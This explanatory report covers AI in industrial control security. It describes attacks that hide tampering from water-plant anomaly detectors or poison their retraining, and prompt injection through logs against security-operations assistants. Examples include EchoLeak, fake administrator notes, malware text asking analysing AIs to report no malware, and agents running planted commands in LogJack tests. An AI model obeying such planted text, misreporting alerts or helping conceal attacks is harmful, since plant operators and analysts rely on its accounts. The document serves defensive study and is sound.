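# Attack surfaces and governance of AI in industrial operations

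## Industrial control systems and the places where AI enters them

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the systems that move valves in a refinery, trip breakers in a substation or dose chlorine in a waterworks. Office information technology (IT) handles email, accounts and files. The two once had little in common because industrial control systems, the part of OT that runs factories and utilities, sat on isolated networks and used specialised hardware. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how operators then connected their plants to business networks, opened them to remote access and bought standard computers and network equipment. These changes left the plants much less isolated from the outside world.

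AI is now arriving over those connections. Operators, the organisations that own or run plants, may use AI to watch their networks for intruders, predict when a pump will fail or advise control-room staff. Suppliers build AI into the equipment and services they sell, and attackers use it too. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor the plants it enters. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, but independent evidence also suggests that detection has slowed. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that defenders in the 2026 industrial survey by the training institute SANS caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025.

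### One loop in a waterworks

A small waterworks might pump treated water into a storage tank above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the engineers want to hold. It starts the pump when the water is too low and stops it when the tank is full enough. Engineers call this a closed loop because the sensor measures the result of each action and the PLC uses that reading to decide the next one. Each cycle takes milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process, and requires no human intervention.

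One layer above the PLC, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software lets people monitor and command many controllers from one place. The SCADA server collects readings from the PLC at fixed intervals, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, and displays the tank on a screen. A control-room operator can use that screen to change the set point or start the pump by hand. The readings also go into a historian, a database that stores a plant's measurements over time. Engineers search it for trends, and a copy of the data usually goes to the business network, where managers use it to plan maintenance and energy purchases.

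Measurements travel up and commands travel down, and an attacker who wants to flood the site can tamper with either. The attacker can send the pump a false command, or falsify the level reading so that the PLC, following its program correctly, keeps pumping into a full tank. If the same false reading reaches the SCADA screen, the control-room operator has no reason to intervene. NIST lists both kinds of tampering among the incidents that operators should plan for.

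Some plants have a further defence, the safety instrumented system, which is a separate control system that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses set limits. It has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the process. Full systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. The waterworks might have a much simpler version, a float switch near the rim of the tank that cuts power to the pump, whatever the PLC commands. The protection comes from independence, since an intruder who controls the PLC still does not control the switch. Some newer designs let the safety system communicate with the ordinary control system, or combine both in one device from one supplier. This gives engineers more information, but it may also give an intruder a path into the safety system.

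### Levels and the buffer zone

The Purdue model sorts industrial systems into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In the waterworks, the sensor and pump are at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the SCADA server at level 2, the historian at level 3, and the office computers above that.

Sorting machines into levels gives the operator a basis for deciding which ones may communicate. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot address the PLC directly. Many operators also place a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between IT and OT. It might hold a second copy of the historian, which office staff can query without opening a connection into the plant.

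A data diode is stricter than a firewall because it lets data pass in only one direction. If the waterworks put one between levels 2 and 3, an intruder who took over the historian could not send anything down to the SCADA server. An engineer working from home could not either, which is one reason operators often settle for firewalls. A firewall's protection depends on its rules, and operators differ most in how they treat traffic leaving the plant. NIST advises them to make outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. This advice matters for AI because many AI products run outside the plant and need a steady supply of its data.

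### Why OT security differs from IT security

Conventional information security prioritises confidentiality, then integrity, then availability. In OT, safety comes first and confidentiality last. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A security measure that locks an account by mistake is tolerable in an office, but in a control room it could keep someone from stopping a pump.

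Industrial control systems also tolerate less delay than office systems. A controller may have to respond within a fixed interval every time, so a security tool that slows network traffic can disrupt the process it is meant to protect. Restarting a machine, the usual fix in an office, may halt production.

OT equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT equipment, and some systems stay in service for more than 20. Old controllers may lack encryption, password protection or error logs, and may not have the memory to add them. Patching is slow even where patches exist, because the supplier and the operator both have to test an update and the operator must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Support often comes from a single supplier, which may withdraw it if the operator installs other firms' security software without approval. Operators therefore work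 around weaknesses they cannot fix. For example, if a PLC cannot run anti-malware software, they can put a firewall in front of it that inspects the content of the traffic. An AI product with frequent model updates is poorly suited to these conditions.

NIST wants plants to be able to fall back from full automation to manual operation, but few operators seem sure they could run that way for long. Zorz reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 40% did not know. By contrast, every security chief in a smaller leadership sample expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of IT.

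Thirty-four percent of the practitioners surveyed reported an OT incident in the previous 12 months, 1.7 times the 2025 rate, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. The 2025 survey had about half as many respondents, so differences in who answered may explain part of the increase.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

"AI" covers software with very different habits, and the differences decide what can go wrong.

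A predictive model learns from past data and produces a number or a label. Given a year of vibration readings, it might estimate the chance that the waterworks' pump will fail within a month. Its output is narrow, so engineers can check it against later events and limit the actions it can lead to.

A language model takes text and produces text, including code and commands. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model can also produce fluent but false answers. In the waterworks, it might summarise maintenance reports or draft a procedure for cleaning the tank.

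An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, stresses that agents work autonomously and make decisions as conditions change. An agent at the waterworks could detect a failing pump, check the stock of spare parts and order a replacement. It could also stop the pump if it had other tools and permissions.

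The table lists typical uses of AI by Purdue level, following *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies.

| Purdue level | In the waterworks | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
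| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA server and screens | Predictive models that alert staff to early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to control-room operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

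Predictive models are thus the main type of AI near the machinery, while language models and agents mostly run on office systems. The table shows where software runs, but software can also affect equipment at other levels. If an agent on the business network at level 4 has an account on the SCADA server, and the firewalls allow that account to connect, the agent can control a pump at level 0. To assess the risk, an operator has to check what each program has permission to do as well as where it runs.

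### How AI changes the attack surface

An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. The waterworks already had a large one before any AI arrived, including the sensor's radio link, the PLC's programming port, the SCADA server and the supplier's remote maintenance connection. A model that predicts pump failures adds its training data, the model file and every reading it receives. An attacker may now be able to manipulate the system through the data fed to the model, without having to break the software.

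The terms for such attacks are not yet settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy for NIST, classifies them by when in a system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). A few basic terms are enough to follow most industrial cases.

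In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged but manipulates its input so that it gives the wrong answer. Suppose the waterworks has a detector that learned how the tank's water level normally changes. An attacker who can alter the level readings might shift them slightly each hour, so that no single change looks unusual while the true level climbs towards the rim.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Someone with write access to the historian could erase the strong vibrations that preceded past pump breakdowns. When engineers next retrain the maintenance model, it doesn't learn to link those vibrations with breakdowns, so it raises no alert when they return. Months may pass between the tampering and the damage, which makes the cause hard to find.

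In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model, or an agent built around one, will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a contractor's maintenance report could include an instruction for any AI reading it to mark the pump's open alarms as resolved. A human reader would find this odd, but a language model may comply because it receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. The effect depends on the model's permissions. If it complies, a model that only writes summaries will omit the alarms from its summary, while an agent with access to the alarm system may close them.

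Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs, even without an attacker, as the process moves away from the data on which the model was trained. If the town gains a new housing estate, the tank will empty faster every morning, and a detector trained on the old pattern will start to raise false alarms. Drift matters for security because its symptoms resemble those of tampering, and because staff who have grown used to false alarms may dismiss a real one.

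### Security tools, plant operations and outside parties

AI enters industrial operations through the operator's security tools, the running of the plant, and outside parties, who may be suppliers or attackers. NIST makes a similar division in a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, released in December 2025, whose focus areas are Secure (protecting an organisation's own AI systems), Defend (using AI for cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes one example under Secure, a power grid that uses AI to balance loads. The project is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI. A supplier's AI would come under Secure once an operator integrates it. For an industrial plant,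 it helps to treat suppliers separately because an operator often cannot inspect or change what a supplier runs.

The operator's security staff choose what data the AI in their own tools sees, set its sensitivity and decide whether it may act alone. They have much less control over who writes its input, because a tool that looks for intruders has to read network traffic, log entries and messages, some of which intruders produce. The tool may only raise an alert for a person to weigh, but some products can also block a connection or disable an account. Dean Parsons, an instructor at SANS, advises operators to resist automatic blocking in control networks, because a false positive could stop a legitimate engineering or safety action. The danger is greatest in an emergency, when staff at the waterworks would be sending commands they almost never send, which a detector could easily mistake for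 an attack.

In plant operations, engineers control the model, at least where they chose it and can change its settings. An attacker usually needs a foothold before reaching the model's inputs, which are mainly sensor readings, historian records and maintenance documents. The documents are the easiest to reach, since contractors and other outsiders write many of them. The model's outputs range in seriousness from a suggested service date for a pump to a new set point or a change to the PLC's program. The operator has its widest choice of safeguards here. It can limit the model to giving advice, program the PLC to refuse set points outside a fixed range, and ensure that no software can override a float switch.

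A supplier chooses its own models, training data and hosting, and decides when to update them. The operator can constrain the supplier only through contracts and access rights. It can demand to know which AI features a product contains, insist on a way to switch them off, and open the maintenance connection only for agreed work. An attacker who breaks into the supplier gains whatever access the supplier has, and the AI's output can change anything that access allows. Attackers often used this route into plants before AI. OPSWAT (2025), a security company that sponsored the 2025 SANS survey, reports that half of the OT incidents in the survey began with unauthorised external access, often through third-party remote maintenance. Operators also have a weak bargaining position. Zorz reports that 58% of respondents would be down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared tomorrow,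 and only 10% could operate indefinitely.

An operator has no control over an attacker's AI and can influence only what that AI finds, such as devices exposed to the internet or engineering drawings on a poorly protected server. The AI's output can move anything the attacker manages to reach. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and look for ways to avoid detection. No setting on the defender's side could have prevented those tests. In a case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which their owners could have fixed.

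## Anomaly detectors at a water treatment testbed

An anomaly detector learns how a plant normally runs and raises an alarm when the readings differ from that pattern. Operators will not let researchers attack a working water plant to test a detector, so many researchers use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its recordings have become a common benchmark for detectors, and researchers have also tested a control agent on them.

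### The plant and its recorded attacks

iTrust, the university's centre for research in cyber security, has run SWaT since March 2015. The plant treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, which iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes in order. Stage 1 draws raw water into a tank, and stage 2 disinfects it and balances its acidity. Membranes in stage 3 filter out solids and bacteria. Ultraviolet lamps in stage 4 remove leftover chlorine, which would damage the reverse-osmosis membranes of stage 5. Stage 6 collects the purified water and uses the reject water to wash the stage 3 filters. Each stage has its own PLC, with a SCADA workstation and a historian above all six.

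Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*, ran the plant continuously for 11 days. Once a second, they logged data from 51 sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and other devices that act on the water). They let the plant run normally for seven days, then attacked it 36 times over the last four. Most attacks changed one sensor or actuator at one stage, and they lasted between a few minutes and an hour. The team intercepted network packets and rewrote the sensor values, so the PLCs ran their normal programs on false readings.

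One attack raised the reported level in the stage 3 tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The PLC responded by pumping water onward while the true level fell below the low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. On another day the team tried to make the stage 1 tank overflow by switching off the pump that empties it and holding the reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes. The readings took nearly two hours to settle.

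### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Engineers train a reconstruction-based detector only on normal readings, so it suits plants that have never recorded an attack. The detector usually uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Because the network cannot simply copy its input, it has to learn the regularities of the process, such as that a tank's level rises when more water flows in than out.

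In service, the network takes the latest window of readings and produces its own version of the newest value from each sensor. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, give the error for n sensors as

ε = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

where x is a sensor's reading and x̂ is the network's version of it. The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ. Take three sensors on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tank level of 0.50 and flows in and out of 0.30 each. If the network misses each value by 0.01, the error is 0.0001. Now an attacker changes the reported level to 0.90 and leaves the flows alone. The network, whose training ties level to flow, rebuilds the level as 0.60, and the error jumps to about 0.03. A threshold of 0.001 would separate the two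 cases easily.

The design that Erba and colleagues studied sets the threshold θ so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below it. It also averages the error over several time steps so that a brief spike does not set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches attacks that cause smaller errors but produces more false alarms.

Researchers score detectors by recall, the share of attack readings that a detector flags, and by precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The F1 score combines both into a number from 0 to 1. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT. The best, an autoencoder that reads 30 seconds of data at a time, reached an F1 of 0.88 and missed about a fifth of the attack windows.

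Results from one plant may not carry over to another. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university. Part of the gap came from three WADI attacks that shift readings by less than the process's normal noise. An attacker who makes only small changes can therefore go undetected without knowing that a detector exists.

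### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues studied a more determined attacker on WADI, using 82 of its sensors, and on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables. The attacker disturbs the physical process and then alters some of the readings in transit from the PLCs to the SCADA system, which feeds the detector.

One attacker knows the detector completely, including its threshold. It runs a copy of the detector, finds the sensor that contributes most to the error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and repeats until the error drops below the threshold. The other attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general type. It records normal traffic, trains its own autoencoder, and passes the attack readings through it to bring them closer to normal. As a baseline, the researchers replayed old readings from a day of normal operation.

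The table shows the detector's recall in each case. In the rows marked "one PLC", the attacker can read all the traffic but alter only the sensors attached to a single controller.

| Concealment | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0.07 | 0 |
| Full knowledge, all sensors | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| No knowledge, all sensors | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Replay, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.36 |
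| Full knowledge, one PLC | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| No knowledge, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On WADI, altering four of the 82 sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The team also ran the attacks live on the testbed, with the attacker controlling every reading. The detector caught four of five unconcealed physical manipulations, but none when they were concealed. The attacker without inside knowledge needed about five milliseconds to compute each false set of readings, well within the ten seconds between the plant's updates.

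*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed from a neural network detector by compromising, on average, 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

### Corrupting what the detector learns

This kind of evasion requires sending different readings to the PLC and the detector. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) assumes a much weaker attacker, who corrupts a single sensor and whose false value reaches both the PLC and the detector. A level reading false enough to make a tank overflow would normally set off the alarm, so the attacker changes what the detector classifies as normal.

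An attacker can exploit the detector's retraining. Processes drift, so engineers periodically retrain a detector on recent readings, leaving out any that raised an alarm. The attacker reports a level slightly off the truth, but not by enough to raise an alarm. After the next retraining, the detector treats that error as normal, and the attacker can report a slightly larger one. In the simpler of the study's two methods, the attacker tries to move halfway towards the final false value each time and takes a shorter step if that would raise an alarm.

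Kravchik and colleagues selected seven SWaT attacks on tank levels and simulated them on recorded data, because they had no access to the plant. When the detector looked at two readings at a time, the simpler method hid all seven attacks. When it looked at 30 at a time, the method still hid six, after 5 to 39 rounds of false data. The researchers retrained the detector after every round. 39 rounds would take nine months at a plant that retrains weekly and more than three years at one that retrains monthly. In that time, natural changes could undo the attacker's work or somebody might notice the odd readings.

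The same study tested three defences. Halving the threshold made several attacks fail. Longer windows forced the attacker to inject more false data and reduced accuracy only slightly: F1 on SWaT fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828 for windows of 30. The third defence, tested on artificial data, ran two detectors with different window lengths side by side. In the harder test, poisoning either detector alone took 5 or 8 rounds, and poisoning both together took 62.

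Training data can also be contaminated by accident. If staff forget to mark an incident in the historian, its readings may enter the next training set as normal operation. Ozbek and colleagues simulated this by adding recorded attack readings to SWaT's normal data. Adding 1%, equivalent to about 100 minutes in a week-long archive, halved the F1 score of their best detector from 0.88 to 0.44. Detectors that compare each new reading with its nearest stored examples did even worse, because a few stored attacks make the next one look normal.

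Older statistical methods held up much better. Principal component analysis, which summarises the readings through a few straight-line relationships, started at 0.81 and lost less than 0.05 in the worst test. A plant that chose the detector with the best score on clean data would have ended up with one of the more fragile ones. The damage in a real plant could be greater than in these tests, because the researchers set every threshold with clean data, which a plant with a contaminated archive may not have.

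### Newer detectors

Some recent detectors treat the plant as a graph, with a link between any two sensors whose readings depend on each other. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, attacked two of these detectors on three datasets, including SWaT. The attacker could not alter the target sensor and could alter only a few others. In one example, the target was the level sensor on SWaT's raw water tank. Small changes to the readings of a flow meter and a pH analyser in the next stage hid real anomalies at the tank and produced false ones, because the detector's assessment of each sensor depends partly on neighbouring sensors. On average the attack lowered F1 by 36% to 50%, so protecting only the most important sensor is of little use with such a detector.

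*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes the arrival times of data but none of the values. Checking whether each value is physically plausible would therefore not detect the attack.

Defences have advanced too. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) trains a detector alongside a second network that searches for the smallest disturbances with the largest effect on the detector's score, so that the detector learns to stay stable under them. An attacker may still find a disturbance that the second network missed. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee instead. Its method adds random noise to many copies of each window, scores them all and uses a percentile of the scores. A small change to the input can move that percentile only by a limited amount. For each window, the method calculates a radius within which no alteration can change the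 detector's decision, with 99.9% confidence. The distance measure allows for shifts and stretches in time, which earlier guarantees handled badly.

That is an improvement, but the guarantee covers only changes within the radius. An attacker who can write any value into a packet can exceed it, and Liu and colleagues did not test on SWaT. On this evidence, a newer architecture gives no protection by itself, and a defence protects only against the changes its designers measured.

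### The limits that physics sets

Defenders can check sensor readings against the physics of the plant. If a tank's reported level holds steady while reported inflow exceeds reported outflow, at least one reading must be false. To avoid detection, an attacker has to falsify several readings consistently while still causing harm, which is far harder than changing a few pixels in a photograph.

Several experiments support the reply. In Erba and colleagues' simulated network, an attacker who replayed old readings from a hand-picked subset of sensors raised more alarms than one who concealed nothing, because the replayed values no longer matched the live ones. This held until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 sensors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that poisoning worked for only four of ten SWaT attacks, and only after the researchers had reduced the size of the false readings.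 It concludes that detectors of this type "cannot easily be manipulated".

The later success in six of seven attacks partly reflects an easier target. The detector in that experiment modelled at most four signals at a time, so few other readings could contradict the false one. In *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*, Kravchik and colleagues (2022) found poisoning much harder at a simulated chemical plant whose controllers respond to every disturbance. The controllers absorbed small false readings, and large ones shut the plant down at once. The attacker needed complete knowledge of the system and two extra models, one to predict how the plant would react and one to predict when it would shut down. With these, all four planned attacks succeeded, though the researchers also counted an attack as a success if the alarm came only just before the shutdown. In separate tests on artificial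 data, poison designed for one type of detector failed every time against another type.

So physics makes an attack harder without ruling it out. The difficulty depends on how many separate points the attacker must control, and a second sensor adds little if it shares a cabinet, a cable and a supplier with the first. Kravchik and colleagues noted in 2020 that redundant sensors protect against faults rather than targeted attacks. The WADI results support this, since control of one PLC's sensors was enough to reduce recall to 0.12. An independent safeguard such as the float switch would still work in all these cases.

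### A year of false alarms

Because attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose a detector checks one window every 10 seconds, or about 3.15 million windows a year, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones. It will raise about 3,150 false alarms a year, or eight to nine a day. If the plant suffers one 30-minute attack that year and the detector flags 90% of the attack's 180 windows, those 162 true alarms will make up about 5% of the total.

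The same detector would look much better on a benchmark, where attacks are more common. Attack readings make up about 12% of the recording from SWaT's attack days, and at that proportion 99% of the detector's alarms would be real. A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Erba and colleagues measured about 1% for their detectors, and at that rate only one alarm in 200 would be real when attacks are rare.

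Staff rarely handle alarms window by window, and grouping adjacent alarms into incidents changes the count. When Erba and colleagues ran their detector on WADI for seven hours without an attack, it produced two ten-minute runs of false alarms, which amount to 120 windows but two incidents. If the 3,150 false alarms also came in runs of 60, staff would face about 53 false incidents a year, roughly one a week, and one real one. The share of real cases would fall from 5% to 2%, but the workload would be bearable. If each false alarm stood alone, there would still be about 3,150 false incidents to one real one. A percentage therefore means little unless the supplier says whether it counts windows or incidents. The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a language-model assistant reads the alarms.

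### Controls for the operator

Poisoning reaches the detector through archived training data, so those data need as much protection as the detector. An operator can store a copy of the data from a known clean period where nobody with access to the historian can overwrite it. Staff should mark every incident, test and sensor fault in the record so engineers can leave those hours out of the next training set.

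A detector should not retrain itself without a named engineer's approval. Each step of a poisoning attack is small, so a comparison with last month's version may show nothing unusual. The engineer should compare the new version with the original and run both on a fixed set of recorded or simulated attacks. If the original flags a falsely low reading from a full tank and the new version does not, the engineer should reject the new version and examine the readings used to retrain it.

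For any quantity that can cause harm, staff should receive at least one measurement by a route that shares no PLC, network or maintenance contractor with the others. In a waterworks, this might be a second level gauge with its own display, or a person who checks the tank level at the start of each shift.

Operators should also track false incidents per week, along with the threshold in use. A rise may mean drift, a failing sensor or tampering. A sudden fall after retraining may also be a sign of poisoning, because a poisoned detector accepts more readings as normal. Staff tired of false alarms will want to raise the threshold, but the experiments on SWaT suggest that a higher threshold also makes poisoning easier.

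Finally, a supplier should disclose how it tested the product. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) report 95% accuracy on SWaT for models they trained on altered attack readings. They derived those readings from the same attack recording they used to test the models. About 88% of that recording is normal operation, so a program that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) calls leakage of test information into training a leading cause of irreproducible results in science that uses machine learning.

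Even "tested on SWaT" is ambiguous. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks in the 2015 data, while iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 and offers two versions of the normal recording. Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds using labelled attacks, which a new customer will seldom have. An operator should therefore ask which recordings the supplier used, whether any attack data influenced the training or the threshold, and how many sensors the simulated attacker could alter. It should also ask how many false incidents the detector raises in a month of normal running, preferably at its own plant.

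## AI assistants in the security operations centre

Alarms from a plant's detectors, firewalls and computers go to its security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch for intrusions and respond to them. A growing number of SOCs use a language model to help read those alarms. Unlike the numerical detectors at the water treatment testbed, these assistants read text, some of it written by attackers.

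### What the assistant does

A SOC gathers log entries from across the organisation in a central database, where fixed rules and detectors raise alerts. When an alert arrives, the assistant retrieves related logs and past tickets, checks how important the affected machine is, and ranks the alert. It then writes a summary and proposes a response, such as closing the alert, passing it to a person, blocking a network address, disabling an account or isolating a computer from the network. If it has the necessary permissions, it also carries out the response.

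Analysts spend much of their time sorting out harmless alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a simple assistant that had read-only access and logged each decision with its reasons. It found every real threat in a test of six synthetic alerts, while fixed rules found 75% of them, and the simulated time per alert fell from 7.5 minutes to 6, but six alerts are too few to prove much. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a harder test from 1,247 alerts, in which the assistant has to fetch its own evidence from a live log database. They study how the assistant decides it has enough evidence to close an alert, because an attack that is missed at this stage may never be reviewed again.

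Industrial operators also have reason to want help because most security analysts were trained on office systems. Dragos' *Building AI for OT Security* presents AI as a way to turn these analysts into competent entry-level OT analysts. But an analyst who depends on the assistant for knowledge of the plant will find it hard to notice when the assistant is wrong about it.

### How attackers write to the assistant

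Logs record what outsiders do, often in their own words. A web server stores the address a visitor requested and the "user agent", a label the visitor's software supplies to identify itself. A login service stores the username someone tried, even if no such account exists. Mail filters keep subject lines, and malware scanners keep file names. An attacker without an account can therefore put a sentence in the defender's database through a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

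The security company LevelBlue demonstrated prompt injection through log files in 2025. In a later test, it put text in the username and domain fields of a Windows login, and a Microsoft assistant then reported a false source address and named the wrong computer. An analyst who trusted that report would have investigated the wrong machine. Microsoft decided the problem did not need an immediate fix.

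Some log fields can hold several pages of instructions. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found that the AI assistant OpenClaw copied nearly 15 kilobytes of text chosen by a visitor into its own logs. Malware authors have also tried putting instructions for AI in their programs. In a Black Hat conference presentation, Nakajima quotes a sample containing a request for any AI analysing it to answer that it had found no malware.

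The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an office assistant, but it has the same weakness as a SOC assistant. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers at Aim Security sent a Copilot user an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email along with the organisation's other content, followed the instructions, and placed internal data in a web request that the researchers could observe. The user did not have to click on anything, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first such exploit against a language model product in real use.

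Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attack on customers. Exploiting EchoLeak required text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send data out. An AI assistant in a security operations centre often has all three, because it reads attackers' log entries alongside network maps and incident records, and may send messages or look up web addresses.

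### How often planted text changes the verdict

Pandey and Bhujang tested OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini on 48 combinations of task, planted text and defence. Each combination used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks. A direct command to ignore previous instructions never made the model label an attack benign. A fake note from a SOC administrator worked much better, as did text that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict of benign. The table shows how often each succeeded against the attack entries.

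| Task and planted text | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted | Marked and filtered | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry: administrator's note | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label the entry: false end of log | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: administrator's note | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: false end of log | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response: administrator's note | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
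| Recommend a response: false end of log | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

No single defence was best throughout, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Averaged over all the attacks, including those that never worked, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Summaries were the weakest point. The false end of log led summaries to leave the attack out or play it down, but almost never to call it benign outright, so a program checking for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every case.

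*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher attack success rate, averaging 83.4% across three commercial models. Of the 12,847 log entries tested, 2,569 contained planted text, some meant to hide an intrusion and some to create false alarms. Splitting the text across several entries, which defeats filters that inspect one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. When filters, stricter instructions and output checks were combined, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

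How much that remainder matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to suppress every alert the intrusion raises, but one who wants to provoke a harmful response needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of succeeding, 50 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. A defence that makes hiding difficult may therefore still be too weak for an assistant that can isolate computers.

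The amount of surrounding data also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project ran 2,250 trials on five small open models. The attack used text in the user-agent field to try to make summaries refer staff to the attacker's email address. It worked in 16.1% of trials overall, but in 60.4% when the assistant had ten log entries, one of them poisoned. A single poisoned entry among 50 or 100 had no effect, and among 100 the search step never passed it to the model. Small batches are normal at a small waterworks with a quiet network, or when an analyst narrows a search to a few suspicious events.

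### Assistants that can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud system logs and run commands to repair faults. It ran each of eight models through 160 trials with commands planted in the logs, and the test software intercepted every command before it could do damage. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of its trials.

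When told to investigate without fixing anything, seven of the models issued the planted command in 2% of trials or fewer, but Llama still did so in 30%. Telling a model not to act is therefore a poor substitute for removing its ability to act. Commercial filters didn't help much either. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, so it would have been unsafe even without an attacker.

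False advice planted in logs can mislead an AI agent even when planted commands fail. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues caused errors in three test applications and left a false explanation in the logs, along with a harmful "repair" such as installing an old, vulnerable version of a program. Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard prompt injections all failed in the setting where false advice worked best.

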